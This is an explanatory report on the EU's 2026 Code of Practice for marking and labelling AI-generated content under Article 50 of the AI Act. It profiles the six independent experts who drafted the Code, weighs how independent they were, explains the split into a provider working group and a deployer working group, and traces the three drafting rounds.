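# Who drafted the EU code of practice on labelling AI-generated content: the chairs, vice-chairs and two working groups

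## The Code and the law behind it

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code) is a voluntary document for organisations that European Union law requires to mark or label AI output. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted it with input from over 180 stakeholders, according to the Commission's press release that day, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

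The Code is based on the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Article 50 contains the Act's transparency duties, which aim to limit fraud, impersonation and manipulation by letting people know when they are dealing with AI or its output. The Code covers Article 50(2), on marking, Article 50(4), on labelling, and Article 50(5), on how the information reaches people. It does not cover Article 50(1), under which people must be told that they are talking to a machine, or Article 50(3), under which they must be told that an emotion-recognition or biometric categorisation system is being used on them.

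### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) applies to providers. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system and wherever it is based. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificial.

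Marking here means adding a signal that software can read. It can be digitally signed metadata attached to a file, or a watermark in the pixels or sound samples that people cannot perceive. A company that offers an image generator under its own brand therefore has to build marking into the product, so that every picture carries the signal, whoever typed the prompt. The technical solution must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The statute gives engineers little more guidance than those four adjectives, which largely explains why a code was useful. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged, or to certain uses that the law authorises in fighting crime.

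Article 50(4) applies to deployers, people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake video at home and posts it for fun is not a deployer. The same person becomes one if the activity regularly brings in money, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An advertising agency that makes a commercial with AI is also a deployer, but its client is not, as long as the client leaves the decisions about AI to the agency. A platform that only carries the finished advertisement is not a deployer either.

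Deployers must label deepfakes with a notice that people can see or hear. A deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles existing people, places, objects, entities or events, and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. For example, a party or broadcaster that makes an AI video of a politician giving a speech must tell viewers that it is AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this definition broadly. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone, and "existing" includes people and things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented person can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. This is a generous reading of "existing", and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can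 settle whether it is right. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the courts. No label is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a news site must label an AI-written account of a council vote that nobody has checked. It need not do so if an editor with the power to change or reject the account has examined its substance and the publisher answers for the result. A spell-check is not enough. The European Commission confirms that media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes,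 so the duty will probably affect little of what a conventional newsroom publishes. The exception covers only text, so the same newsroom would have to label a deepfake even if its editors had reviewed it carefully.

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information clearly and distinguishably, at the latest when they first encounter the content, and in line with any applicable accessibility rules. A notice at the start of a video can satisfy this, but one that appears only in the terms of use cannot. A deployer who expects viewers to join halfway through a video should repeat the notice where possible.

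A deployer therefore cannot rely on the provider's marking in place of a label, because viewers cannot see a watermark that only software can detect. One organisation can owe both duties. If a company builds its own video generator and uses it to make a lifelike avatar of its chief executive, then as the provider it has to mark the file, and as the deployer it has to label the video.

### What signing the Code changes

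Under Article 50(7), the Commission encourages and facilitates codes of practice that help organisations carry out these duties. The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for much of the AI Act, facilitated this one. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds providers and deployers whether or not they sign.

A code gets its legal weight from an adequacy assessment, in which the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assess whether following the code is enough to meet the duties in Article 50. Without a positive assessment, signing the code would be much less useful for showing compliance. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may impose common rules through an implementing act, which would bind everyone in scope.

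The Code has two sections, the first for providers and the second for deployers. An organisation may sign either or both, but it cannot pick individual commitments within a section, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. A senior executive has to sign, and the organisation can later withdraw. Companies that Article 50(2) does not directly cover may also sign Section 1 if they develop AI models or sell marking and detection tools, because other providers may build on their work.

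The main benefit of signing the Code is simpler dealings with the regulator. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, and they will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the Code's measures. They may also count those measures in its favour when they set a fine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

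Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the law. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects such a company to explain how its measures satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis against the measures in the Code. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its technical solutions.

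Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) state in both sections of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can still be in breach, and the authorities still decide each case on its facts. The European Commission therefore overstates the Code's effect when it describes it, on its page about the signatories, as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance".

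### The Code and the guidelines

The Commission also issued guidelines on Article 50, which it wrote itself with input from member states, the AI Board and respondents to a public consultation. The guidelines cover the whole of Article 50 and deal with its scope, definitions and exceptions. The independent experts wrote the Code, which consists of practical measures for Article 50(2), (4) and (5).

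Under the Commission's guidelines, an advertisement that shows a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake, provided it is unlikely to mislead people about the car. If the car itself looked better than the one on sale, the advertisement could be a deepfake, and the advertiser would consult the Code to find out what the label should look like and where to put it. Similarly, the guidelines help a provider work out whether its output needs a mark, and Bontcheva and colleagues set out how to apply one. For most audio, images and video, they call for signed metadata together with an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four statutory requirements. Article 50 does not specify how many layers of marking to use.

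Work on the Code and the guidelines ran in parallel, but the Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, forty days after it published the Code. The experts therefore completed their measures for deepfakes before the Commission had finalised its explanation of what counts as a deepfake, although a draft had already gone out for consultation.

The guidelines are not binding, and at first they were not formally in effect. According to the covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption had to wait until all the language versions were ready. By 5 November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page offered the text in 23 languages and described it as adopted but gave no adoption date.

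### Who took part

The AI Office organised the process. It issued a public call in September 2025, checked who was eligible, appointed the six experts and invited observers. It also has its own interest in the Code because it enforces Article 50 for some systems, mainly those where one company supplies both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

Six experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of two working groups. Kalina Bontcheva chaired Working Group 1, on marking and detection by providers, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired Working Group 2, on disclosure by deployers, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan as vice-chairs.

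Participants, who joined through the public call, included providers of generative AI systems, developers of marking and detection techniques, associations of deployers, civil society organisations, academics and very large online platforms. Observers were European and international organisations that did not meet the criteria of the call but had relevant expertise. Both groups could attend the plenaries, working group meetings and technical workshops. Member states gave their views through the AI Board, which later helped to assess the finished text.

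The Commission's descriptions of who drafted the Code do not quite match. In its press release, it describes the six experts as drafting the Code "with input from" stakeholders, while on its policy page it attributes the drafting to the "eligible stakeholders who replied to a public call". The first version fits better with the Commission's question-and-answer page, which has the same title as the Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. There, the experts develop the text and take account of feedback over three rounds of consultation. The page puts the number of participants at over 187, which seems to include member states and observers.

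### From publication to application

The adequacy assessment took about a month. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board endorsed it the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão. The AI Omnibus, a law dated 8 July that amends the AI Act, replaced the separate assessments by the Commission and the Board with a single assessment by the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The change does not weaken the Code's standing, because both bodies made favourable findings.

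About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and new companies. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 for Section 1 (providers) and 219 for Section 2 (deployers), so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are listed only as providers. xAI and Midjourney, two well-known makers of image generators, are on neither list. The deployers are more varied and include advertising agencies, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

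The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with no grace period for deployers. Deployers do not have to go back and label deepfakes made before that date, but they must label older AI-generated text if it is published on or after that date, unless the exception for reviewed text applies. The AI Omnibus gave some providers more time. Under the new paragraph 4 on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page, providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). Systems launched from 2 August onwards had to comply from the start.

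## The six independent experts and how they were chosen

### The call and the selection

The AI Office recruited the six experts through the same public call as the participants. It opened the call on 4 September 2025, alongside a consultation on Article 50, with a deadline of 2 October for both. It later extended the deadline to 9 October, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office's notice of the call, says that the chairs would prepare the first draft, taking the consultation results into account.

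Applicants could ask to join as participants or to lead a group. A few days after the call opened, Werner (2025) summarised the conditions for leaders in *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*. Leaders had to be academics or other independent experts. They would write successive drafts without pay, working every week and intensively at times. The AI Office might publish their CVs and declarations of interest.

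Nobody could be both a participant and a chair or vice-chair. Participants commented on the drafts, often for a company or an association, and the chairs and vice-chairs decided how to handle those comments. Without this rule, someone could have lobbied for a change and then approved it.

The AI Office checked applications and chose the six experts in October. The opening plenary took place on 5 November, 27 days after the application deadline. Bertuzzi (2025) reported their appointment the same day in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*, for the news service MLex. The European Commission's policy page on the Code gives the month of the selection but not the number of candidates or the reasons for the choice.

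The AI Office had recruited chairs in this way once before, in 2024, for a code of practice on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Generative AI providers see first steps for EU code of practice*, reported that the process for the labelling code would probably follow the same pattern. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) is therefore a useful guide to what the office looks for in a chair, though it does not govern the later appointments. It lists three criteria: expertise in the subject, ability to do the job, and independence. Candidates could show ability through earlier work such as moderating large discussions or summarising comments from many parties.

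The six write in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) that the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, and took geographical and gender diversity into account.

### Working Group 1: three computer scientists

Kalina Bontcheva, the chair, has spent much of her career working on false information online. The University of Sheffield's *Professor Kalina Bontcheva* lists her as Professor of Text Analysis and a member of its research group on natural language processing, the automatic analysis of human language. She conceived and led PHEME, one of the first projects to study how software could detect and track misinformation on social media, according to the Centre for Freedom of the Media's *Professor Kalina Bontcheva*. She was later scientific director of WeVerify, another EU-funded project.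 In December 2017 she gave evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry into fake news, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Kalina Bontcheva*.

She was also speaking publicly about deepfakes years before the AI Act existed. In an interview with Ignatidou (2019), in *A scientist's opinion*, she warned that deepfakes look credible, are harder for citizens to verify and can make politicians appear to say things they never said. She also mentioned their use in online abuse campaigns, such as those against journalists.

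Most of this work is about checking whether content already in circulation is true. Marking shows only where content came from, not whether it is true. On paper, Bontcheva's background therefore fits the detection side of her group's task better than the watermarking side.

Dino Pedreschi, one of the two vice-chairs, is a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. Virginia Morini, a postdoctoral researcher in the computer science department, and Daniele Gambetta, a doctoral student in AI, helped him, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. The Code's title page names only the six experts. After publication, Pedreschi said the work had already inspired similar legislative initiatives elsewhere, particularly in California, where he and his colleagues were working with lawmakers.

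The title pages of both the first draft and the final Code list him as a vice-chair of Working Group 1. The first draft also calls him "Co-Chair" of Working Group 1 in one place and vice-chair of Working Group 2 in another, but these are misprints.

Christian Riess, the other vice-chair, is a professor of computer science at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Germany, where he works in applied cryptography. This field bears directly on signed metadata, one of the two layers of marking that the Code normally requires. Anyone can add "made with AI" to a file or delete it, so the information is much more useful with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The signature is reliable only if the key used to create it stays secret, so the final Code requires signatories to keep their private signing keys confidential, except where the setting makes that impossible, for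 example when a system runs locally on a user's machine.

In *AI needs a label*, an interview with his university, FAU, Riess also explained that the second layer is needed because large platforms often strip metadata from files automatically, whereas a watermark can survive publication.

### Working Group 2: two media scholars and a lawyer

Anja Bechmann, the chair, is professor of media studies at Aarhus University in Denmark and director of DATALAB, its centre for digital social research. She studies the collective behaviour of people and AI, and threats to democracy such as misinformation, according to Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code*. She had previously served on one of the Commission's expert groups on disinformation.

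She also contributed to a report on technology companies and democracy that the Danish digital ministry published in February 2025. The report found that Danes did no better than chance at telling whether an image was AI-generated, which is a strong argument for labels.

Giovanni De Gregorio, a vice-chair, holds a chair in law and technology at Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon and is a vice-dean there. He is the only one of the six with a post in law. In the university's *The Code of Practice for the Transparency of GenAI Content* (2026), he highlighted two results of the process: the specifications for the design and placement of labels, and the common EU icon.

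Madalina Botan, the other vice-chair, is an associate professor at SNSPA, a university in Bucharest that specialises in political studies and public administration. She coordinates the Center for Media Studies.

### How the six match the criteria

The AI Office clearly matched people to subjects. Bertuzzi noted on the day of the appointments that the leaders of the group on technical solutions had a more technological background, while those of the group on deepfakes came from media studies and law. But the division is less sharp than this suggests, because both chairs had worked on misinformation for years, Bontcheva with software and Bechmann with social science methods.

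Specialisation also left gaps in the leaders' expertise. Working Group 1 had no lawyer among its leaders, although its main job was to turn a statute into measures that a regulator could check. Some of Working Group 2's problems were technical, but none of its leaders was an engineer. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues asked stakeholders for help with the technical side of audio labels and of an interactive feature to show exactly what AI had generated or changed. The two groups said they worked in "close collaboration", so each could presumably draw on the other's knowledge.

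The evidence on experience is more uneven, assuming "experience" meant roughly what "ability" had meant in 2024. Bontcheva had coordinated a European research project, Bechmann had sat on a Commission expert group, and De Gregorio helped to run a law school. The public profiles of Pedreschi, Riess and Botan contain less about managing large groups with conflicting interests, though that may only reflect what universities choose to put on their websites.

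The six experts work in six countries: Denmark, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Romania and the United Kingdom. One of the two people in charge of drafting the code held her post in Sheffield, in the UK, where the AI Act is not domestic law. In their 2024 article *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer, a consultant, argued that well-known experts from abroad would make the general-purpose AI code more legitimate and easier for non-European companies to accept. They also called for strong EU representation. The six fit that advice fairly well.

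The balance between women and men is exact, with three of each. Both chairs are women, and three of the four vice-chairs are men.

All six experts are academics. The call was also open to independent experts outside universities, but the selection criteria did not include diversity of employers. People from newsrooms, consumer groups or technology companies could join as participants, but none of them drafted the code. The conditions probably favoured academics, because a professor can often fit unpaid public work into the job. An employee of a company or campaign group would find it harder to spare the time and to show that their employer had no stake in the result.

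### Independent of whom?

The six call themselves "a group of independent Chairs and Vice-Chairs" in the first draft, and the same words appear in the second, which the European Commission (2026) released in March. Neither passage explains whether they were independent of the companies that the Code affects, the Commission that wanted it written, or both.

The European AI Office defined independence in its 2024 call. Chairs had to have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity. Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the drafting and were expected to act in the public interest. As worded, this definition could cover ties to a government as well as to a company, but the history of the role suggests that companies were the main concern.

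Zenner and Kutterer trace that history to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Many auditors of its first version, from 2018, thought that companies had committed to too little. The Commission then pressed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pushed the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer say the AI Office used that experience as a blueprint. They expected the chairs of the general-purpose AI code to be its "de facto pen holders", which made their independence crucial to the code's credibility and balance. On this account, the main purpose of an independent chair is to stop companies from writing their own rules.

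The Commission used "independent" in a similar way for the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises on general-purpose AI. When it invited applications, it required members to "remain independent of any AI provider". Under the call text (European Commission, 2025), however, it can dismiss members who no longer meet the independence requirements. The Commission evidently considers experts independent even if it has the power to appoint and remove them.

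The experts were independent of companies but still heard from them. Synthesia, which sells software for making AI videos, gave oral evidence to the chairs and vice-chairs of both groups and showed them its product in depth, according to its *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. It also sent detailed written comments in every round, aimed at keeping the Code proportionate and workable, and welcomed several changes in the final version. Synthesia had an obvious interest in the outcome, but hearing from it did not give the experts a stake in the result. They could hardly have written workable rules for video generators without talking to people who make them.

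Independence from the Commission is harder to establish. The six were university academics, and the Commission did not pay them for the work, so it could not withhold a fee if it disliked a draft. But they needed employers who would let them spend months on unpaid work, and two other Pisa researchers also helped Pedreschi.

The AI Office also had a good deal of influence over how the experts worked. It chose them, ran the process and commissioned some of the research they used. According to Bertuzzi, at least one of these studies, on ways of marking AI-generated audio, was under way by April 2025, more than six months before the experts took up their roles. The office had therefore decided on some of the research questions before it could consult the chairs. Once the Code was finished, the Commission helped judge whether it was adequate.

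Besides the studies, the six experts drew on 187 written submissions to the consultation, workshops, technical standards and other academic literature. Public funding does not in itself make a study biased, and appointing experts is different from telling them what to write. Still, the Commission's role is a reason to read "independent" narrowly. The experts did not work for the Commission and were supposed to have no personal stake in the result, but the Commission defined their task and controlled the process.

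Publishing the declarations of interest would let outsiders check the first kind of independence, from companies. The call allowed for publication but did not promise it. The European Commission offers a list of the working groups' participants on its policy page but does not mention CVs or declarations there, though it may have published them elsewhere. Nothing in the experts' public profiles points to a conflict of interest, but a university profile need not mention consultancy work, shareholdings or research funding. On those points, anyone without access to the declarations has to rely on the AI Office's checks.

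## Why the work was divided between two working groups

Working Group 1 (WG1) dealt with marking and detection by providers, and Working Group 2 (WG2) with labelling by deployers. The European Commission explains on its policy page that the groups follow the structure of the transparency obligations in Article 50.

| | Working Group 1 | Working Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Article 50 | Paragraphs 2 and 5 | Paragraphs 4 and 5 |
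| Who has the duty | Providers | Deployers |
| What they must do | Mark AI output and make it detectable | Label deepfakes and certain published text |
| How people find out | By using a detection tool | By seeing or hearing the label |
| Part of the Code | Section 1 | Section 2 |

Providers have to build marking into their systems before anyone knows what the systems will be used for, while deployers have to decide whether a particular piece of content needs a label, given its audience and context. Garina (2026), in *What the EU’s New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes*, similarly writes that WG1 looked at technical feasibility and WG2 at how people receive and understand the information.

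Article 50(2) sets four tests for the provider's technical solution, and WG1 had to turn them into criteria a company could check. In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues treat a solution as effective if people can access and understand the detection result. It is reliable if it can tell the system's output from other content under normal conditions, which signatories measure with error rates. It is robust if it still works after someone compresses, crops or screenshots the file, films it off a screen or deliberately attacks the mark. It is interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems. Signatories have to meet these tests with their techniques combined, so one technique can make up for a weakness in another.

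Article 50(4) contains no such list. WG2 had to decide what a label should look like, where it should go and how long it should stay there. This called for a different kind of evidence from WG1's, and few experts could have judged both well. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues asked stakeholders on WG1's behalf how to mark software code, very short texts and the output of AI agents and games. For WG2, they asked for eye-tracking studies, experiments, surveys and focus groups on how people respond to labels.

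For comparison, the general-purpose AI code had four working groups, according to the European Commission. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance.

### One video, two sets of duties

Suppose a newspaper wants to report a speech that a mayor gave behind closed doors. Its staff use a commercial video generator to make realistic footage of the mayor giving the speech, and the newspaper publishes it on its website. The footage is a deepfake even if every word is accurate, because it is not authentic. The generator's provider has signed Section 1 of the Code, and the newspaper has signed Section 2.

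The provider has to add both signed metadata and a watermark. Under the European Commission's guidelines, both the picture and the sound need marking, so the mayor's synthetic voice should remain detectable if someone extracts the soundtrack. The provider also has to offer a detection tool, which must be open to the public because they may see the video. Access is normally free, although smaller providers may charge heavy users. The provider does not have to add a visible label. It would have to apply the same marking if the newspaper had generated a cartoon.

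The newspaper has to put a label on the video with the letters "AI" as its main element, where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner. The label must appear at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption, such as an advertising break. The newspaper may use the free EU icon or an equivalent of its own. It would struggle to claim the lighter rules for creative works, because the Commission's guidelines require the standard label when a deepfake is both informative and creative.

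The newspaper then uploads the video to a social media platform that strips out the metadata. The watermark should survive this. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the watermark a "robust backup" for the metadata. The visible label also survives if the newspaper embedded it in the picture. But the Code permits an overlay that only appears to be part of the video, and an overlay on the newspaper's own website would not follow the file to the platform. Embedding the label is therefore safer for a video that is likely to spread.

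Finding the watermark may be harder than preserving it, because different watermarks generally need different detectors, and without the metadata a viewer may not know which company's generator made the video. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to address this, for example by adding a "signpost", a publicly readable signal that indicates which detector to use, or by running a shared detector with other companies. Until then, a suspicious viewer may have to try one company's tool after another.

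The platform does not breach Article 50 by stripping the metadata, because merely distributing a video does not make the platform a provider or a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. Even platform owners that signed Section 1, such as Google and Meta, can choose whether to preserve metadata on their platforms. The Code requires the generator's provider to state in its terms or documentation that deliberately removing metadata is prohibited, but those terms presumably do not bind a platform that never agreed to them.

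The newspaper remains responsible for its label. The Commission suggests that deployers use contracts with their distributors to keep labels visible, but a local newspaper is unlikely to get a large platform to agree to such a clause. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, separately requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks from misleading content, and marking deepfakes prominently is one way they can do this.

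### Cases near the boundary

The same newspaper might publish an AI-written report on the mayor's budget. If an editor reviews the report and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it, the newspaper does not have to label it. The provider of the text generator still has to mark the text, because the exception for reviewed text applies only to deployers, such as the newspaper. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough under the Code. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because text that short is often hard to watermark reliably.

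Even in longer text, watermark detection is less dependable than in images or video. Providers may therefore restrict access to detection to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. A fact-checker could find a watermark in an unlabelled newspaper article, and both the provider and the newspaper could still be complying with the law. The watermark shows that a machine produced the text but not whether an editor reviewed it.

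The two duties also differ for private use. A person who puts deepfakes on a family Christmas card does not have to label them, but the provider of the image generator still has to mark them. Before the guidelines came out, Garina wrote that the platform is responsible when private individuals post AI-generated content. Under the guidelines, however, Article 50 does not require a platform that only distributes the content to add the missing label.

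The European Commission invites companies that are both provider and deployer to sign both sections. Some may take on the second role unintentionally. If the newspaper retrained an existing video generator on its own archive and put the result into service under its own name, it would become the provider of a new system and would have to ensure that its output was marked. Google, Meta and Microsoft signed only Section 1, but if any of them used a deepfake in its own advertising, it would be a deployer without the benefits of signing Section 2.

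The boundary is least clear where a provider helps a deployer with labelling. In Section 1, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to offer users an option to add a visible label as soon as they generate something. This measure for providers is optional because Article 50(2) requires only machine-readable marks, but the label has to follow the design and placement rules in Section 2. A deployer that uses the option keeps its labelling duty. If the generator put the label on the mayor's video in a corner where the newspaper's own logo covered it, the newspaper would have to fix the problem.

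### What the groups shared

The Commission asked both groups to consider how information reaches people under Article 50(5) and how the organisations that make, use and distribute AI content should cooperate.

The deadline in Article 50(5), first interaction or exposure, falls at different times for marks and labels. For a label, it is when people first see or hear the deepfake. For a mark, the European Commission interprets it as when someone who wants to check the content opens the detection tool. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "first exposure", since the person may have watched the video many times by then. But it is hard to see how an imperceptible watermark could meet the requirement otherwise.

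The groups held a joint workshop on 18 November 2025, a month before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), participants discussed how the duties in Article 50(2), (4) and (5) connect with one another and with other EU laws. They also discussed cooperation between organisations, how to balance standardisation with flexibility, and when a label or notification is most useful to people. At WG2's own workshop the same day, participants discussed whether cryptographic verification could help with disclosure, although this technology was mainly WG1's subject.

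The overlap came up again in the last round of meetings before the final Code. Workshops in that round covered how machine-readable marks, visible labels and an EU icon could work together, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act*.

### What the division gained and what it left open

The division let the chairs and vice-chairs concentrate on problems close to their own fields. It also suited the organisations that later signed, about four in five of which had signed only one section by November 2026. A bank that occasionally publishes a deepfake, for example, can commit to the labelling rules without adopting twenty pages on watermarks and error rates. Organisations interested in both subjects could join both groups. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that specialises in video, did so and commented on each section in turn.

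The division fits less well with effectiveness, one of the four tests for technical solutions, because it depends on whether people understand a detection result. That is much closer to the expertise of WG2's leaders. The Code sets no numerical measure for effectiveness and instead calls for a user-based assessment, though studies with user panels are optional.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that took part in the drafting, also saw a gap between marking content and informing people. In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, it said that even if companies apply technical marks consistently, they still have to work out how to communicate the information to people. It warned that signals people cannot interpret may give them a false sense of security or make them doubt authentic content. It wanted the common icon to lead people to further information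 about how the content was made or edited.

WG2 had a similar idea. In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues reported that stakeholders and research pointed to an interactive label with a second layer, showing what AI had changed, as a promising way to improve trustworthiness. A viewer of the mayor's video might click the icon and learn that the voice was synthetic. This feature needs both groups' work, because the label has to draw on reliable information about the file. The second draft also acknowledged that not all deployers would have access to the technology. The final Code encourages deployers to provide such a layer where they can, but leaves a common version for the EU icon to a task force, so the feature that would most directly connect the two sections was unfinished when the Code came out.

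The two sections do not fully share a vocabulary either. Partnership on AI called for a common glossary, because inconsistent terms make it harder to educate users and to develop technical standards. Only Section 1 of the final Code has a glossary, and its definitions apply only there. It defines "end-user", for example, which Section 2 uses without defining. This probably causes little confusion, but it would have been easy to fix. Each section also provides for its own task force, one to improve marking and detection and the other to develop the icon, so the two task forces will have to keep coordinating their work.

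Article 50 itself sets no binding rules for platforms, so a combined working group would have faced the same limit. Much the same is true of companies that only supply AI models for others to build on. The first draft would have required signatories that supply models to build marking into them, but the final Code only encourages it. Partnership on AI was concerned about this change, although it accepted the legitimate case against a requirement that could burden open-source and smaller developers.

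## How the chairs ran the drafting

The six experts worked in three rounds. In each round they met participants and observers, then published a text. After each of the two drafts, they also collected written comments through an online survey.

| Round | Meetings | Text | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 and 18 November 2025 | First draft, 17 December 2025 | 23 January 2026 |
| Second | January 2026 | Second draft, 5 March 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
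| Third | Spring 2026, over by 22 May | Final Code, 10 June 2026 | None |

The European Commission allowed seven months for the whole process. Counting from the opening plenary on 5 November, the experts took five days longer.

### The three rounds

WG1 held its first workshop on 17 November, on the feasibility of marking techniques, interoperability, standards and governance. WG2's workshop and a joint workshop followed the next day. WG2's participants debated exceptions for non-deceptive uses and how to treat content that is only partly AI-made, according to the European Commission. The chairs and vice-chairs presented preliminary ideas at all three workshops and asked for written input. They published the first draft on 17 December.

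The Commission's timeline lists the next meetings on 21 and 22 January, while Bontcheva and colleagues count five meetings and workshops that month in the second draft. Both could be right, since the November round fitted three sessions into two days. If all five took place on those two dates, participants had little more than a day to use what they learned there in their written comments, which were due on 23 January.

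On 4 February, representatives of the working groups presented their progress to MEPs and exchanged views with them, according to the European Parliament. The MEPs belonged to a joint working group of the internal market and civil liberties committees that monitors how the AI Act works in practice. The second draft, a month later, included contributions from these MEPs and from the member states.

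The chairs and vice-chairs presented that draft to the AI Board on 20 March and answered questions, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The survey stayed open for another ten days. The Board would later help assess the Code, so it made sense to hear its objections while the experts could still act on them.

The third round of meetings was over by 22 May, but none of the sources cited here gives the exact days. The Commission's timeline had planned it for April, "to be confirmed", and the experts had expected in the second draft to meet in March. *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*, by the civil society network CADE, describes the round as complete. Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office* dates that piece to 25 May and the Commission's own article on the meetings to 22 May. The Commission had reported on the November workshops the day they ended.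 If it was as prompt this time, the meetings took place in May, and the experts had about three weeks to turn the last discussions into a final text.

### How many took part

The published participation figures measure different things. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues report 187 written submissions to the public consultation. The European Commission counts contributors instead, citing "over 180 stakeholders" in its press release, and Universidade Católica Portuguesa gives the same figure. Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code to ensure transparency* puts the number of stakeholders selected to contribute at 200, some of whom may have said little or nothing.

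The figure of "over 187 participants" on the Commission's question-and-answer page does not fit with the others. Since 187 is an unusual number to round to, someone probably mistook the number of submissions for the number of participants. The experts write of "hundreds" of participants and observers, but they may be counting individuals, since one organisation could send several people.

Adding these figures would count many organisations more than once, because the same company could answer the consultation, join both groups and comment on both drafts. A fair summary is that about 180 to 200 stakeholders took part, most of them presumably organisations.

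### What the experts said about their method

Each draft opens with a statement by the six experts. In the first, Bontcheva and colleagues said their text was high-level and broad mainly because they had wanted broad agreement on the structure, commitments and measures first, and because they had "insufficient time" to work out detailed proposals on every issue.

The first reason makes sense in a negotiation with some 200 parties, because arguing over the size of a label is of little use if the rule behind it may be dropped. The second is an admission that time was short. The draft's appendix of sample icons also seems rushed, because one of them came from a single prompt to the free version of ChatGPT.

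They also published the questions they had not yet answered. In December, WG1 asked about whole categories of content, such as software code. By March, it mainly asked whether its revised measures would work and whether its definitions were clear. WG2 also became more specific, first asking what an icon should be and later showing samples that the Commission had designed.

They warned in both statements that consensus "might not be possible on all aspects" and described their task as balancing conflicting views. In his interview with FAU, Riess said that companies wanted solutions that were cheap to implement and did not spoil the content. Civil society, he said, wanted people to know when they were looking at AI output, without exposing anyone's private information. He suggested judging the rules by whether journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and police could detect the marks in their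 daily work. This is a good test, but nobody could run it until the Code was in use.

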